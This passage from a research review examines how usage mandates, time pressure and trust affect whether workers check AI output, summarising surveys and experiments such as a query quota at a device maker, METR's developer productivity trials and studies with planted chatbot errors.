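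Workers can't report errors they didn't notice, so a survey can miss overreliance, which includes accepting wrong output. This limits the conclusion of SurveyMonkey (2026), from a survey with the broadcaster CNBC, that workers who use AI "show no signs of overreliance". To detect accepted errors, researchers need to give workers output with known errors. With logs of what people open and run, which a later section covers, researchers can at least tell whether they looked at the output.

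Some surveys measure what people think ought to happen, but a worker who believes in review may have no time for it. HCAMag's *Less than 1 in 5 workers trust AI without human oversight* reports a survey by the company Connext Global of 1,000 Americans who use AI in their daily work. Of these, 70 percent said that reliable AI needs human review, and 17 percent said it could run with minimal human involvement.

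Connext also asked how long it takes to correct AI output that needs it. According to HR Dive, a trade publication, nearly half said it took about as long as doing the task by hand, and 11 percent said it took longer. A worker who is free to choose can do such tasks herself. If her employer requires her to use AI, she can save time only on the output she doesn't correct, which gives her a reason not to look for mistakes.

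### Confidence and critical thinking in the same people

None of these surveys relates a person's distrust to that same person's checking. *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) comes closest. The researchers, from Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft, used Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, to recruit 319 people who used generative AI at work at least once a week. They asked each participant to describe three real tasks they had done with AI, one in which it created something, one in which it supplied information and one in which it gave advice. Participants who had no example of one type could substitute another. Removing vague and duplicate answers left 936 tasks.

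For each task, participants said whether they had thought critically and explained their answer. They also rated, from 1 to 5, their confidence in AI's ability to do the task, in their own ability to do it without AI, and in their ability to evaluate the output. At the end they answered general questions about their trust in generative AI and their tendency to reflect on their work. They reported critical thinking in 555 of the 936 tasks, or 59 percent.

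Lee and colleagues then estimated how each rating was related to the odds of reporting critical thinking, with the other ratings held constant. The coefficients in the table are theirs, and the last column converts them into changes in the odds.

| Increase in | Coefficient | Change in the odds of reporting critical thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in AI on this task (one point) | −0.69 | Down by half |
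| Confidence in one's own ability (one point) | 0.26 | Up 30% |
| Confidence in evaluating the output (one point) | 0.31 | Up 36% |
| General tendency to reflect (one standard deviation) | 0.52 | Up 68% |
| General trust in generative AI (one standard deviation) | −0.01 | No detectable change |

The first result is large. A worker with a 59 percent chance of reporting critical thinking on a task would have about a 74 percent chance with one point less confidence in AI, and about a 42 percent chance with one point more.

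General trust in AI made no difference to checking once the model accounted for confidence in AI on the particular task. Lee and colleagues suggest that the task ratings may already capture its effect. If so, asking people how much they trust AI in general is a poor way to predict who checks, because someone may trust it with an email but not with a contract.

These results fit the checking rule fairly well. Low confidence in AI corresponds to a high chance of error, and confidence in evaluating the output corresponds to a good chance of finding one. The participants' written explanations cover the rule's other terms. Avoiding a bad outcome was a motive for 116 of the 319, including a pharmacist who could face suspension over a faulty document. Lack of time was an obstacle for 44. One of them, a sales representative, used AI to save time because missing a daily quota could mean losing the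 job, and didn't "have much room to ponder over the result".

That is a first-hand account of pressure reducing checking, though nothing in it suggests that the representative distrusted AI. Others had reasons for checking less that were unrelated to pressure. Fifty-eight participants found it hard to inspect the output, often because they didn't know the subject, and 11 said that careful checking was not part of their job. One of the 11 wrote marketing campaigns that another part of the team verified.

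Critical thinking also includes more than checking, so participants could answer yes because they had reworded a prompt or changed the tone of an email. But the two most common practices did involve looking for errors, with 125 participants testing the output against objective criteria, such as whether code ran, and 114 comparing it with outside sources or their own knowledge.

### Why the correlation does not prove that distrust causes checking

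Checking can lower confidence when it reveals an error. Suppose 100 workers all rate their confidence in AI at 4, and half of them, chosen at random, check its output. Ten of these 50 find an error and lower their rating to 2. In a survey taken afterwards, everyone with a rating of 2 would have checked, compared with 40 of the 90 people with a rating of 4. Low confidence would be correlated with checking, even though it had no effect on who checked. Lee and colleagues collected their confidence ratings after the work was done, so this may explain some of their result. Checks that find no errors can raise confidence, which would push the correlation in the other direction.

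The task can also affect both answers. A lawyer may have less confidence in AI when she asks about an obscure statute than when she asks it to tidy a memo, and she may check its output on the statute because a mistake could lose the case. The model accounts for the type of task but not for how serious an error would be.

Participants may also have adjusted their answers to be consistent with each other. Someone who has just said that she didn't think critically about a task may rate AI as excellent at that task to justify herself. Lee and colleagues warn that some participants confused less effort on the task with less effort in critical thinking, often when they were satisfied with the output. That confusion alone could make satisfied users appear less critical than they were.

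Distrust of AI on a particular task still probably makes people check more when they have the time. The association is strong, and a sensible user would behave that way. But the true effect could be much smaller than a halving of the odds. To measure it, researchers would have to change people's confidence at random, for example by telling a random half of them that the AI often fails at the task, and then observe how much they check.

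It is even less clear what the result means for reluctant users. The survey covers only tasks people gave to AI, so it leaves out the tasks they kept for themselves because they distrusted AI most on them. A usage mandate would bring some of those tasks into the sample, and the people doing them might have the least confidence in AI and the least time. Lee and colleagues recorded pressure only where participants mentioned it, so their results can't show whether the link between distrust and checking holds under a quota.

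### Trusting a tool because the company approved it

An employer's decision to provide a tool can affect how people check. Ali, Rodríguez Velázquez and colleagues (2026), in *AI Adoption Across a Multinational Workforce*, studied a technology company with more than 300,000 employees as it introduced an AI search tool for questions about matters such as pay and leave. They interviewed ten employees, surveyed 25 and examined search logs. The interviews describe how people decided whether an answer was good enough to act on. This was not a case of reluctant reliance on an agent, because the tool answers questions rather than carrying out tasks, and employees could still use the old search system.

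Employees did much of their checking outside the tool. They compared its answers with the old system's or asked colleagues, managers or the human resources department, especially when a question was complex or the stakes were high. One interviewee said, "I will not sell my house because of an AI answer," and described consulting managers, colleagues, friends and a spouse before a big decision.

In the survey, 13 of the 25 respondents said they never or rarely clicked the sources shown with an AI answer. Ali and colleagues found that some people skipped the sources because the answer was enough for their needs, while others judged whether it was plausible or asked a person, so not clicking isn't necessarily a sign of deference. A record of clicks would not include a conversation with a colleague, which may be a better check than clicking the sources.

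Some employees seemed to accept answers because they came from an internal system. One interviewee thought that people "innately trust things internally" and were trusting AI too much. The interviewee was describing other people, but Ali and colleagues also conclude that employees sometimes trust an answer because it came from an approved platform, without looking at the source.

This differs from the shifted responsibility described earlier, in which a worker checks less because she feels someone else will answer for the mistake. An interviewee who worked on the tool said the company's message to employees was "You can use AI, but the risk is on you." If employees trusted the tool anyway, they probably took the company's approval as evidence that it was accurate.

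A company's approval of a tool is some evidence that the tool is reliable, since the company has reasons to test it before giving it to staff, but it is poor evidence that any particular answer is correct. This tool drew on the company's own human resources articles, which employees complained were hard to find and badly labelled. Even a reliable search tool can give last year's leave policy if nobody has updated the article.

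Confidence in institutions also predicted trust in AI in the much larger survey by Gillespie and colleagues. In their model, confidence in institutions and safeguards had a coefficient of 0.62, compared with 0.23 for expected benefits and −0.08 for perceived risks. But the institutions were governments, technology companies and similar bodies, and the safeguards were mainly laws, so the result only indirectly supports the idea that an employer's approval affects trust.

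Ali and colleagues interviewed only ten people, six of whom had helped to introduce or support the tool. If an employer's approval does raise trust, the effect should be strongest on people with little experience of the tool. A programmer who has seen her agent call a function that did not exist has better evidence than her employer's endorsement, while a new colleague who has never seen the agent fail may take a mandate to use it as a sign that its code is safe to approve.

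## Workplace experiments on required and observed use

Unlike a survey, an experiment can show how people under a mandate would have behaved without it, by imposing the mandate on some workers and not on similar ones. In 2019 a Chinese online education company ran such an experiment on its sales workers, who booked trial classes for prospective students aged 4 to 15. The workers could let an algorithm choose the teacher for each class, but they mostly chose the teacher themselves.

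### Three weeks without a choice

*How Forced Intervention Facilitates AI Adoption*, by Cao, Hu and colleagues, describes a three-week experiment in which the company took this choice away from some of its sales workers. Of the 171 workers, 59 had to use the algorithm for every booking, 53 had to book by hand, and 59 could still choose. The company enforced the rules through the booking screen. For workers who had to use the algorithm, it replaced the list of available teachers with a button that made the booking for them.

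Before the experiment, workers used the algorithm for 21 percent of their bookings. Three weeks of required use raised that share by 15.8 percentage points over the following month, when everyone could choose again. Imperial College London's *Why business leaders should force employees to use AI* gives the increase as "almost 16%", which makes it sound smaller than it was, because 15.8 points is a rise of about three quarters from the starting share. These workers still made more than 60 percent of their bookings by hand.

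The algorithm did about as well as people. The company counted a lead (a prospective customer) as converted if the family bought lessons within 17 days of the booking. After adjusting for dates, workers and leads, Cao and colleagues estimate that conversion was 0.3 percentage points higher under required use than under free choice (95 percent interval about −0.7 to +1.3). The algorithm also saved workers the trouble of picking a teacher, so those who had avoided it were showing algorithm aversion in the strict sense.

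### How avoidance kept the distrust alive

The workers had been free to try the algorithm for months but hadn't noticed how good it was, apparently because they tended to use it on their worst leads.

Suppose good leads convert 20 percent of the time and poor ones 5 percent, whether the worker or the algorithm picks the teacher. A worker who keeps the good leads and gives the algorithm the poor ones will see 20 percent of her own bookings succeed and 5 percent of the algorithm's. She concludes that the algorithm is much worse than she is and keeps giving it the poor leads, so the next month's results seem to confirm this.

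The programmer in the earlier example made her agent look better than it was by giving it easy work. The sales workers made their tool look worse than it was by giving it work at which anyone would fail. In both cases, the users learned nothing about how the tool would do on the work they kept for themselves.

Required use broke the cycle because the algorithm then received good leads as well. Cao and colleagues argue that this let workers learn how well it performed, and that habit alone can't explain why they kept using it. In *Can force adoption solve AI resistance?*, an interview published by CUHK Business School, Cao says a habit should have affected everyone similarly. Instead, changes in use varied widely. One worker's use of the algorithm fell by 42 percentage points from before the experiment to after it, and another's rose by 85. Workers whose conversion rate rose more during the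 three weeks increased their use more afterwards. Among workers who were free to choose throughout, changes in conversion did not predict changes in use.

Cao and colleagues also found that workers used the algorithm more on high-quality leads after the order ended. This is weaker evidence of learning, since workers could simply have formed a habit after three weeks of booking every lead with the algorithm.

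The workers may have drawn a slightly inaccurate lesson. Conversion rose by an average of 1.6 percentage points in both the required group and the free group, so the requirement had little to do with the increase. A worker who credited the algorithm for her better sales in June was wrong about the cause, although she was right if she concluded that it did no worse than she did. Luck must have mattered too, because each worker in the required group made only about 70 bookings in the three weeks. Staff could come to trust a poor tool for the same reason if their company introduced it just before a good month.

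Thirty of the 171 workers left before the experiment ended, which could have skewed the results if those who quit were mostly people who hated the algorithm. But 81 percent of the required group stayed, compared with 80 percent of the free group.

This experiment is the best evidence available for the case of mistaken distrust in the adoption game, where pressure helps the people under it. It studied a fairly simple tool, years before AI agents. Cao and colleagues inferred workers' beliefs from their behavior and did not ask them directly. Cao also warns in the interview that pressure without a clear context may increase resistance. This is plausible, but the experiment didn't vary how the company explained the order.

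The lasting effect surprised the researchers. They had set out to test the algorithm fairly. If it had been worse than the workers at choosing teachers, the same three weeks could have revealed that.

### Two hundred queries a month

The sales workers could obey the order only by doing their jobs, because the algorithm made the bookings. Using a general-purpose assistant isn't tied to doing the job in this way, so an employer that wants staff to use one may count how often they do. For *When Less Is More*, Gong, Hou and colleagues (2026) had access to the logs of a company that did this. They call the company, which makes medical devices in China, MedTech Corp to protect its identity.

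On March 1, 2025, MedTech gave about 5,000 office, sales and research staff an AI assistant that could search the company's technical documents, customer records and regulatory files. By the end of the month, only 14.8 percent had tried it. The chief executive's office then required everyone to submit at least 200 queries a month. Employees who missed the target once would get a warning, and those who kept missing it would be fined 200 yuan, about 2 percent of average monthly pay.

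The share who had ever used the assistant rose to 46 percent by the end of April and 59 percent by the end of June. Gong and colleagues don't claim to measure the mandate's effect, because it applied to every branch at once, but it is hard to think of another reason for so sudden a jump. After three months under the mandate, about four in ten employees still hadn't submitted a query.

The people who did use the assistant mostly aimed for the 200-query threshold. In 12 percent of the months in which an employee used it at all, the employee submitted exactly 200 queries, and in 95 percent the total was 220 or less. Economists call this clustering "bunching". If people had asked questions only when their work raised them, so many would have had no reason to stop at 200. Daily use also rose late in the month, from about 3 percent of the month's queries per working day in the first half to 7 or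 8 percent in the last few days.

The logs included the text of every query, so Gong and colleagues could classify what people asked. They counted a query as repeated if it exactly matched an earlier one from the same employee that month. They used a language model to label the rest as related or unrelated to the employee's work, and its labels agreed well with those of three human judges on a sample of 1,000. Overall, 31 percent of queries were repeated or off-task.

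That 31 percent is only an approximate measure of gaming, because gaming depends on why someone sends a query. An employee might repeat a question because the first answer was poor, and the researchers would wrongly count it as gaming. Another might invent 50 questions about heart valves on the last day of the month, and the researchers would count them all as work. The second error seems likely to be larger, because employees who knew that managers could read the logs had a reason to make their padding look like real work. The true share of gaming could therefore be well above 31 percent.

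Employees who game the usage count use the assistant without relying on it. An employee who sends the same question 40 times and ignores the answers has no need to check them. The company's count still makes her look like a keener user than a colleague who asked ten questions and used every answer.

### What disappeared when the target fell

Employees complained that 200 queries took too much time, and in July headquarters lowered the target to 100. It announced the change in a memo, which some branches treated as an order and others as a suggestion. Nineteen branches switched immediately, eight between August and December, and 15 kept enforcing the old target for the rest of the year.

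This muddle let Gong and colleagues estimate the effect of the lower target by comparing changes in use at branches that had switched with changes at branches that hadn't. Suppose average use fell by 40 queries between June and August in a branch that switched in July, and by 10 in a branch that kept the old target. Holidays or fading interest, which affect both branches, may explain the drop of 10, so the estimated effect of the lower target is the remaining drop of 30. The actual calculation covers 42 branches over ten months and compares each employee's use with her own use in other months.

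| Monthly outcome per employee | Effect of the lower target | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All queries | −28.7 | −40 to −17 |
| Repeated or off-task queries | −26.0 | −32 to −20 |
| Other work-related queries | −2.7 | −12 to +6 |
| Sales (sales staff only) | +7% | +1 to +14% |

About 90 percent of the queries that disappeared were repeated or off-task. Queries with the highest score for relevance to the employee's job rose by 11.5 a month. Employees still clustered, but now at 100, and a quarter of active users exceeded 110. The average fell much less than the target did, partly because many employees had never come close to 200.

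Employees who had tried the assistant before it was required also sent fewer repeated and off-task queries after the target fell. An employer therefore can't assume that only people who dislike a tool will game a quota for it.

The comparison assumes that the two sets of branches would have changed in the same way if none had switched. Local managers decided when to switch, so the timing wasn't random. Before the change, employees averaged 88 queries a month in branches that later switched and 67 in branches that never did. That gap isn't small, though it could be due to chance. But the two sets were following similar trends before the switch, and employees kept bunching at 200 until their own branch announced the new target, so the finding that pointless queries fell seems reliable.

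The rise in sales deserves more caution. It comes from just over 500 sales staff in eight branches, although it remains when Gong and colleagues leave out any one branch. It is also large for its supposed cause. If each of the 26 pointless queries took three minutes, dropping them would free about 80 minutes a month, less than 1 percent of working time. The time saved could have had a larger effect if the rush to reach 200 came just when sales staff would otherwise have been closing deals. Better queries could also have led to better sales pitches. Gong and colleagues can't separate these explanations.

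*The Double-Edged Sword of Mandatory AI Adoption* (Gong, Li and Pu, 2026), a teaching case from Hong Kong University, almost certainly describes the same company as the longer study, so it probably isn't independent support. The pseudonym, the date of the order, the target, the fine and the July cut all match, and Gong, Li and Pu also worked on the longer study. The case adds that the warning applied only below 180 queries. Employees who submitted exactly 200 therefore submitted 20 more than they needed to avoid a warning, perhaps because the screen showed them their total and 200 was the number everyone knew. The case also reports that employees with more queries had lower sales. This correlation by itself doesn't show that queries reduced sales, since people with few customers have more time to fill a quota.

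Gong and colleagues do not know whether employees used the assistant's answers at all. Their logs end where checking would begin.

### When an evaluator can see who relies on AI

MedTech's employees knew their employer wanted them to use AI more. People who suspect their employer wants them to use it less may cut back when their use is visible. Almog (2025) tested this in *Barriers to AI Adoption* by hiring 450 American freelancers through Upwork to sort blurred images into 16 categories, such as bears, boats and ovens.

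For each of 50 images, a worker first chose a category and then saw an AI recommendation. If the two differed, she could keep her answer or switch to the AI's. Almog told everyone that the AI was right 85 percent of the time. He also told them that a human resources specialist would score their work, and that about 30 percent of them would get an offer to do the job again for double the pay.

A third of the workers, chosen at random, heard that the specialist would see only how accurate they were. The rest heard that the specialist would also see how often they switched to the AI's answer. All the workers knew that the specialist had instructions to judge only how accurate they were likely to be if they repeated the task with the same AI.

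Workers whose reliance on the AI was visible switched to its answer on 26.2 percent of images, compared with 30.5 percent for workers whose reliance was not visible. Their final accuracy was also lower, at 76.4 percent compared with 79.1 percent. Switching less often hurt their chances of being rehired, because people got only about 55 percent of the images right before seeing the AI's recommendation, and no worker was more accurate alone than the AI.

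Almog explains this with a rule. Let p be how sure the worker is of her own answer and κ the chance that the AI is right. If she cares only about accuracy, she should switch to the AI's answer whenever p is below κ. If she expects the evaluator to mark her down for switching, she should switch only when p is below κ − λ, where λ is the expected penalty measured in accuracy. With κ at 85 percent and λ at ten points, a worker who is 80 percent sure of her answer will keep it, although the AI is more likely to be right.

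The workers were right that people penalise reliance, at least judging by their own behaviour. When Almog rehired some of them to score one another's records, they deducted slightly more for three extra switches than for one wrong answer, even though they could earn more by favouring the colleagues who would be most accurate.

To find out what workers feared, Almog let them choose a sentence for the public feedback on their profiles. Among workers whose reliance on AI was visible, 25.8 percent chose one saying they had confidence in their own judgement, compared with 11.9 percent of those whose reliance was private. Almog concludes that workers worry about seeming to lack that confidence. But he had just reminded the visible group that heavy reliance on AI might concern future employers, which probably accounts for some of the difference. The reminder can't explain the fall in reliance, because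 it came after the images.

### Rejecting more is not checking more

Workers whose reliance on the AI was visible were less willing to accept its answers, but they don't seem to have checked them more carefully. When their answer differed from the AI's, they decided slightly faster than workers whose reliance was private, who took about ten seconds, though the difference could be chance.

Almog also simulated the effect of randomly rejecting 14 percent of the AI answers that workers with private reliance had accepted. Their gain from using the AI would have fallen from 23.8 percentage points to 20.4, close to the actual gain of 20.3 among workers with visible reliance. The extra rejections by workers with visible reliance were therefore about as useful as random ones. This makes the share of AI output that people reject poor evidence of how well they check it.

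This matters for usage mandates because an employee's recorded use of AI can count both for and against her. She may have a quota to meet and a manager who thinks less of people who lean on AI. She could satisfy both by sending many queries and acting on few of the answers. Nobody in these experiments faced both pressures at once, so how common that response is remains unknown.

The image task also makes checking easier than it is with an agent, because a disagreement told the worker exactly where to look.

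### Developers who misjudged their own speed

People in the experiment by Cao and colleagues underrated a tool until they were required to use it, but the nonprofit evaluator METR found people overrating a tool they were free to ignore. In that study, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, and a simulated coin flip decided whether AI was allowed on each one, though they never had to use it.

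A task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took about 119 when AI was allowed. The developers had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24 percent, and afterward they still believed it had cut it by 20 percent. Outside experts were also wrong, with economists predicting a saving of 39 percent and machine learning researchers 38 percent.

These developers had used the tool for weeks without noticing that it slowed them down, whereas the sales workers changed their minds within three weeks. This is probably because the sales workers found out which families bought lessons and could compare their results with those of earlier months. The developers did each task only once and never learned how long it would have taken the other way. A company that based a mandate on its developers' own estimates could have required a tool that made them slower without either the company or the developers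 noticing.

The slowdown finding is dated because it comes from older tools, mainly a code editor running Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. METR ran into a different problem when it tried to update the result. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a second trial, which began in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. In the raw results, tasks took 18 percent less time with AI for the returning developers and 4 percent less for the new ones, although neither figure is statistically distinguishable from zero.

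METR considers even these figures unreliable, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and between 30 and 50 percent of those who did said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks that the coin flip assigned to be done without AI. Another said they avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it.

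A few missing tasks of that kind can hide most of the effect. For example, a developer might have ten tasks, nine of which take two hours each with or without AI. The tenth takes 20 hours by hand and two with AI. Across all ten, AI cuts her work from 38 hours to 20. If she keeps the tenth out of the trial, the researchers will find that AI saves her no time.

METR therefore thinks the true speed-up was probably larger than its estimates. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) tries to adjust for the missing tasks and developers. The adjustment, which uses assumptions deliberately chosen to favour a high figure, raises the overall speed-up in METR's data from about 6 percent to 20 percent.

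A more recent METR study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), gave everyone the same job, making an AI training script run faster, so participants couldn't hold tasks back. Each person was randomly assigned one of two models. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of active work to match what people with the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. Since everyone had an AI model, the study measures progress between models and doesn't show how people would have done without one.

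A developer who turns down paid work to avoid coding by hand may still distrust AI, even though she seems to use it willingly. METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which made slow manual work less attractive whatever developers thought of AI's accuracy.

The withheld tasks show a problem with studying reluctant users by comparing work with and without AI. Sceptics opt out of using the tool when use is optional, but enthusiasts drop out of experiments that take it away, so the remaining volunteers are more sceptical than developers in general. A study that recruited only these volunteers would overestimate reluctance.

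### When a requirement teaches anything

Only Almog's experiment measured something close to checking as an outcome, and it concerned pressure to use AI less. None of the studies measured how carefully people under a usage mandate checked the AI's output.

| Study | What varied | Measure of belief about the tool | Nearest measure of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues | Required, barred or free use | None, inferred from use | None |
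| Gong and colleagues | A target of 200 or 100 queries | None | None |
| Almog | Whether an evaluator saw reliance | None | Time spent and accuracy when the worker and the AI disagreed |
| Becker and colleagues, 2025 | Whether AI was allowed | Expected and perceived speed | Recordings of how developers spent their time |

The screen recordings in METR's first trial are the most detailed of these records. Researchers labelled 143 hours of them to within about ten seconds. Such recordings can show how long someone spends reading AI output, but the trial did not require anyone to use AI, and the developers' beliefs about speed are not the same as trust in the code.

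The experiments by Cao and colleagues and by Gong and colleagues differ on whether required use corrects mistaken distrust, and the design of the requirement explains much of the difference. The education company required its workers to use the algorithm on all their leads, including the good ones they had been keeping back. MedTech required a set number of uses, which employees could reach by repeating questions, without giving the assistant a task that mattered to them or learning how well it would handle one.

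The size of the target also mattered. The target of 100 still led to bunching, but the share of repeated and off-task queries fell from 31 to 18 percent. Gong and colleagues observed no branch without a target after March, so they can't say whether a target of 50, or no target at all, would have been better still. Some pressure may have been useful, since few employees tried the assistant before there was any.

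Required use also would not have helped if the algorithm had been bad at choosing teachers. The workers' distrust would then have been correct, and three weeks of compliance would have reduced the company's sales. In the study of stockbrokers mentioned earlier, people's opinion of a system they had to use got worse with time. An employer that requires a tool for a few weeks and keeps a comparison group at least finds out whether its workers' distrust is justified.

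What people learn from required use also depends on whether they can see the tool's mistakes. The sales workers got feedback without checking anything, because they could see whether a family bought lessons. An agent's errors can stay hidden for months. Suppose the programmer's agent gets one change in ten wrong, and she approves 50 changes unread during a three-week mandate. Five are faulty, but only one causes trouble in that time. Having seen one failure in 50, she may estimate the error rate at 2 percent, well below the 6.25 percent at which checking stopped being worth her time in the earlier example. The mandate would have removed her justified distrust, and she would have had to read the changes to find out that it was justified.

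## Laboratory experiments on trust, pressure and deference

Laboratory experiments come closer to measuring checking than the workplace experiments did, because researchers can plant errors in a tool's output and see who catches them. They can also watch people monitor a machine, as older studies did with a simulated factory and a driving simulator.

### Monitoring pumps and self-driving cars

Muir and Moray (1996), in *Trust in automation. Part II*, had operators run a simulated milk pasteurisation plant whose pumps they could control by hand or leave on automatic. The less operators trusted the automation, the more they monitored it. They also tended to switch to manual control when they distrusted the automation.

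An operator who saw a pump misbehave could take over from it, so watching it was clearly useful. A worker required to use an agent may not be able to take over. If the programmer finds a fault in the agent's billing change, her employer may expect her to send it back to the same agent, which makes finding the fault less useful to her. The result is good evidence that distrust is associated with monitoring when people can act on what they see, but weaker evidence about people who can't.

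A later attempt to repeat the experiment did not reproduce Muir and Moray's finding that trust in a machine rests first on faith, then on its dependability and finally on its predictability. Jieun Lee (2020), in *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control*, rebuilt the pasteuriser and tested 12 students, then repeated the experiment with engineering students only. In both groups, dependability was the best predictor of trust from the start. This discrepancy concerns how trust develops, so it doesn't count against the link between distrust and monitoring.

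Hergeth and colleagues (2016), in *Keep Your Scanners Peeled*, found a similar link by tracking drivers' eyes. Thirty-five people sat in a simulated self-driving car while doing a visually demanding task unrelated to driving. Those who reported more trust in the automation monitored it less often, and when a driver's trust rose during the session, their monitoring tended to fall. A general tendency to be nervous, and so to distrust machines and check everything, could explain the differences between drivers but not the changes within one drive. However, an uneventful drive could have both raised trust and made monitoring seem pointless, without one causing the other.

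A sample of 35 gives better evidence of a correlation's direction than of its size. If the correlation in such a sample were −0.4, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from −0.65 to −0.08, which is close to zero.

In *A Meta-Analytic Approach to Investigating the Relationship Between Human-Automation Trust and Attention*, Sato, Inman and colleagues (2023) combined three experiments and distinguished trust based on what the automation achieves (performance), how it works (process) and what its designers meant it for (purpose). People looked at the automation less when they had more trust in its performance, but trust based on process or purpose made no detectable difference. This fits the earlier point that only some kinds of distrust give people a reason to check.

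*Investigating shifts in driver attention and trust* (2025) seems to show the opposite. It tracked the eyes of 34 people in a simulator, and drivers with more trust looked longer and more often at the displays inside the car, especially while the automation was driving or handing over control. These drivers may have been checking what the automation was doing, or they may have stopped watching the road, which would be consistent with the earlier finding.

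Gaze measures only the effort people put into checking, and someone who looks often can still miss a lot. In the 1993 experiment described earlier, the people least inclined to trust automation caught the fewest failures.

### Wrong answers planted in a chatbot

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, by Shaw and Nave, reports three experiments that directly counted the errors made by 1,372 people. Each participant answered seven questions from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which the obvious answer to each question is wrong. The best-known question of this type asks how much a ball costs if a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The obvious answer is 10 cents, but the correct answer is 5 cents.

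Most participants had an AI assistant, GPT-4o, beside each question and could choose whether to consult it. Hidden instructions made it answer some questions correctly and give the obvious wrong answer, with a short, confident explanation, to others chosen at random.

The first experiment took place in a university laboratory with 359 people, 121 of whom had no AI assistant. The others consulted the assistant on just over half of the questions. When they did, they followed its answer 92.7 percent of the time if it was right and 79.8 percent of the time if it was wrong. People without the assistant got 45.8 percent of the questions right. People with it got 71.0 percent right when its answer was correct and 31.5 percent right when its answer was wrong. Those last two figures include questions on which they didn't consult it.

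Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning accepting the AI's answer in place of one's own reasoning, without evaluating it. The 80 percent figure makes the damage look greater than it was, because many of these people would have got the question wrong anyway. Wrong advice lowered accuracy by about 14 percentage points across all questions, but people consulted the assistant on only about half of them. If those who consulted it would otherwise have done as well as people without one, roughly 27 right answers were lost for every 100 times someone consulted a faulty assistant. In the other 50 or so cases where people followed the wrong advice, they would have been wrong without it.

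Participants who followed a wrong answer may also have checked it first. One might work through the question about the ball, arrive at 10 cents and be reassured that the assistant agrees. Shaw and Nave would count her as having surrendered, although she did check and the check failed. Their planted errors were the ones a hasty check would confirm. The experiments are therefore a better measure of how many errors get through than of how hard people looked, which they measure poorly.

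People with the assistant were also more confident, averaging 77 percent compared with 65 percent for people without it, although about half of the assistant's answers were wrong. Confidence did not fall detectably as the number of wrong answers a participant faced went up. If workplace users are similar, the people who let the most errors through may not know it, which is another reason to doubt what users say about their own checking.

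A real agent would normally be wrong much less than half the time. Research on automation complacency suggests that people miss more failures when failures are rare, so programmers could catch a smaller share of an agent's errors than participants caught in this experiment. But programmers can run the code, and these participants had no such test.

### Did distrustful participants do better?

In the first experiment, people who trusted AI more were much more likely to follow wrong answers. Each increase of one standard deviation in trust multiplied the odds of following a wrong answer by about 3.5. If someone with average trust followed wrong answers 80 percent of the time, someone with trust one standard deviation lower would follow them about 53 percent of the time, and someone one standard deviation higher about 93 percent.

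Reasoning ability mattered about as much. By the same calculation, a participant who scored one standard deviation higher on a short intelligence test would follow wrong answers 48 percent of the time rather than 80 percent. Distrust may give a person a reason to check an answer, but she also needs the ability to spot the error.

The estimate for trust has the same weakness as the survey by Lee and colleagues. Participants rated their trust in AI after finishing the questions, so some of the difference in trust may be a result of catching errors rather than a cause of it.

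Distrustful people also tended not to consult the assistant. In the second experiment, 170 of the 485 participants used it once or never, and they trusted AI less than the others. The quality of the assistant's answers made no detectable difference to these participants' accuracy, as one would expect if they weren't reading the answers. A usage mandate would affect this group most, but the experiment shows very little about how they would treat answers they had to read. They might examine every answer with suspicion, or they might give up and copy it.

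### A thirty-second limit

In the second experiment, Shaw and Nave gave 228 participants 30 seconds per question and let the other 257 take as long as they liked. The time limit cut accuracy from 46.9 to 32.6 percent on questions without the assistant and from 51.9 to 38.9 percent on questions with it.

People with the limit did not consult the AI more often: they used it on 49.9 percent of questions, compared with 53.9 percent for people without a limit. The limit did change what happened after the AI gave them a wrong answer. The table uses figures that Shaw and Nave pooled from all three experiments. Subtracting the changes they report gives the approximate figures in the first row.

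| Condition | Followed the wrong answer | Rejected it and answered correctly | Rejected it but still answered wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit, bonus or feedback | About 76% | About 18% | About 6% |
| 30 seconds per question | 80% | 6% | 14% |
| Bonus and feedback | 58% | 37% | 5% |

About three quarters of the people who rejected a wrong answer went on to find the right one when they had no time limit, but fewer than a third did when they had 30 seconds. Some of the failures under the time limit may have been timeouts, which Shaw and Nave counted as wrong answers.

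Shaw and Nave conclude that time pressure increased cognitive surrender, with odds about three times as high. A safer conclusion is that people in a hurry remained about as willing to reject the AI but were much worse at replacing its answer with a correct one. The odds compare following a wrong answer with successfully rejecting it, and most of the change came from a sharp drop in successful rejections. The share who followed the assistant hardly changed, and in the analysis of the second experiment alone it fell slightly, from 74.6 to 72.3 percent. The 95 percent interval for the odds is also very wide, running from almost no effect to a tenfold one.

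For the programmer, this would mean that she stays just as suspicious under a deadline, but her suspicions help her less. She might notice that something about the refund code looks wrong, replace it with her own version and get that wrong too. A manager who saw her reject the agent's code would think the review had succeeded.

The experiment also bears indirectly on whether distrust still protects people under pressure. Participants who trusted AI more were more likely to follow the assistant, with odds about 2.5 times as high for each additional standard deviation of trust. The time limit did not detectably change this relationship, though the estimate is rough enough that the limit could have weakened or strengthened the effect of trust on the odds by about a third. Still, the result does not support the idea that distrust stops mattering when people are short of time. The only pressure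 in the experiment was the time limit, though, and participants who distrusted the assistant could choose not to use it.

An earlier experiment did find that time pressure makes people rely more on algorithms. *Human Trust in AI* (Irlenbusch, 2026), a selective review of economic experiments, describes a study by Jung and Seiter (2021) in which participants under time pressure became less confident in their own forecasts and more willing to use an algorithm's. The results may differ partly because Shaw and Nave's participants had to spend part of their 30 seconds consulting the assistant. An agent has usually finished the work before the user looks at it, so the user can save a lot of time by accepting it unchecked. Time pressure may therefore increase deference to agents more than it did in Shaw and Nave's experiment.

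### Paying people to be right

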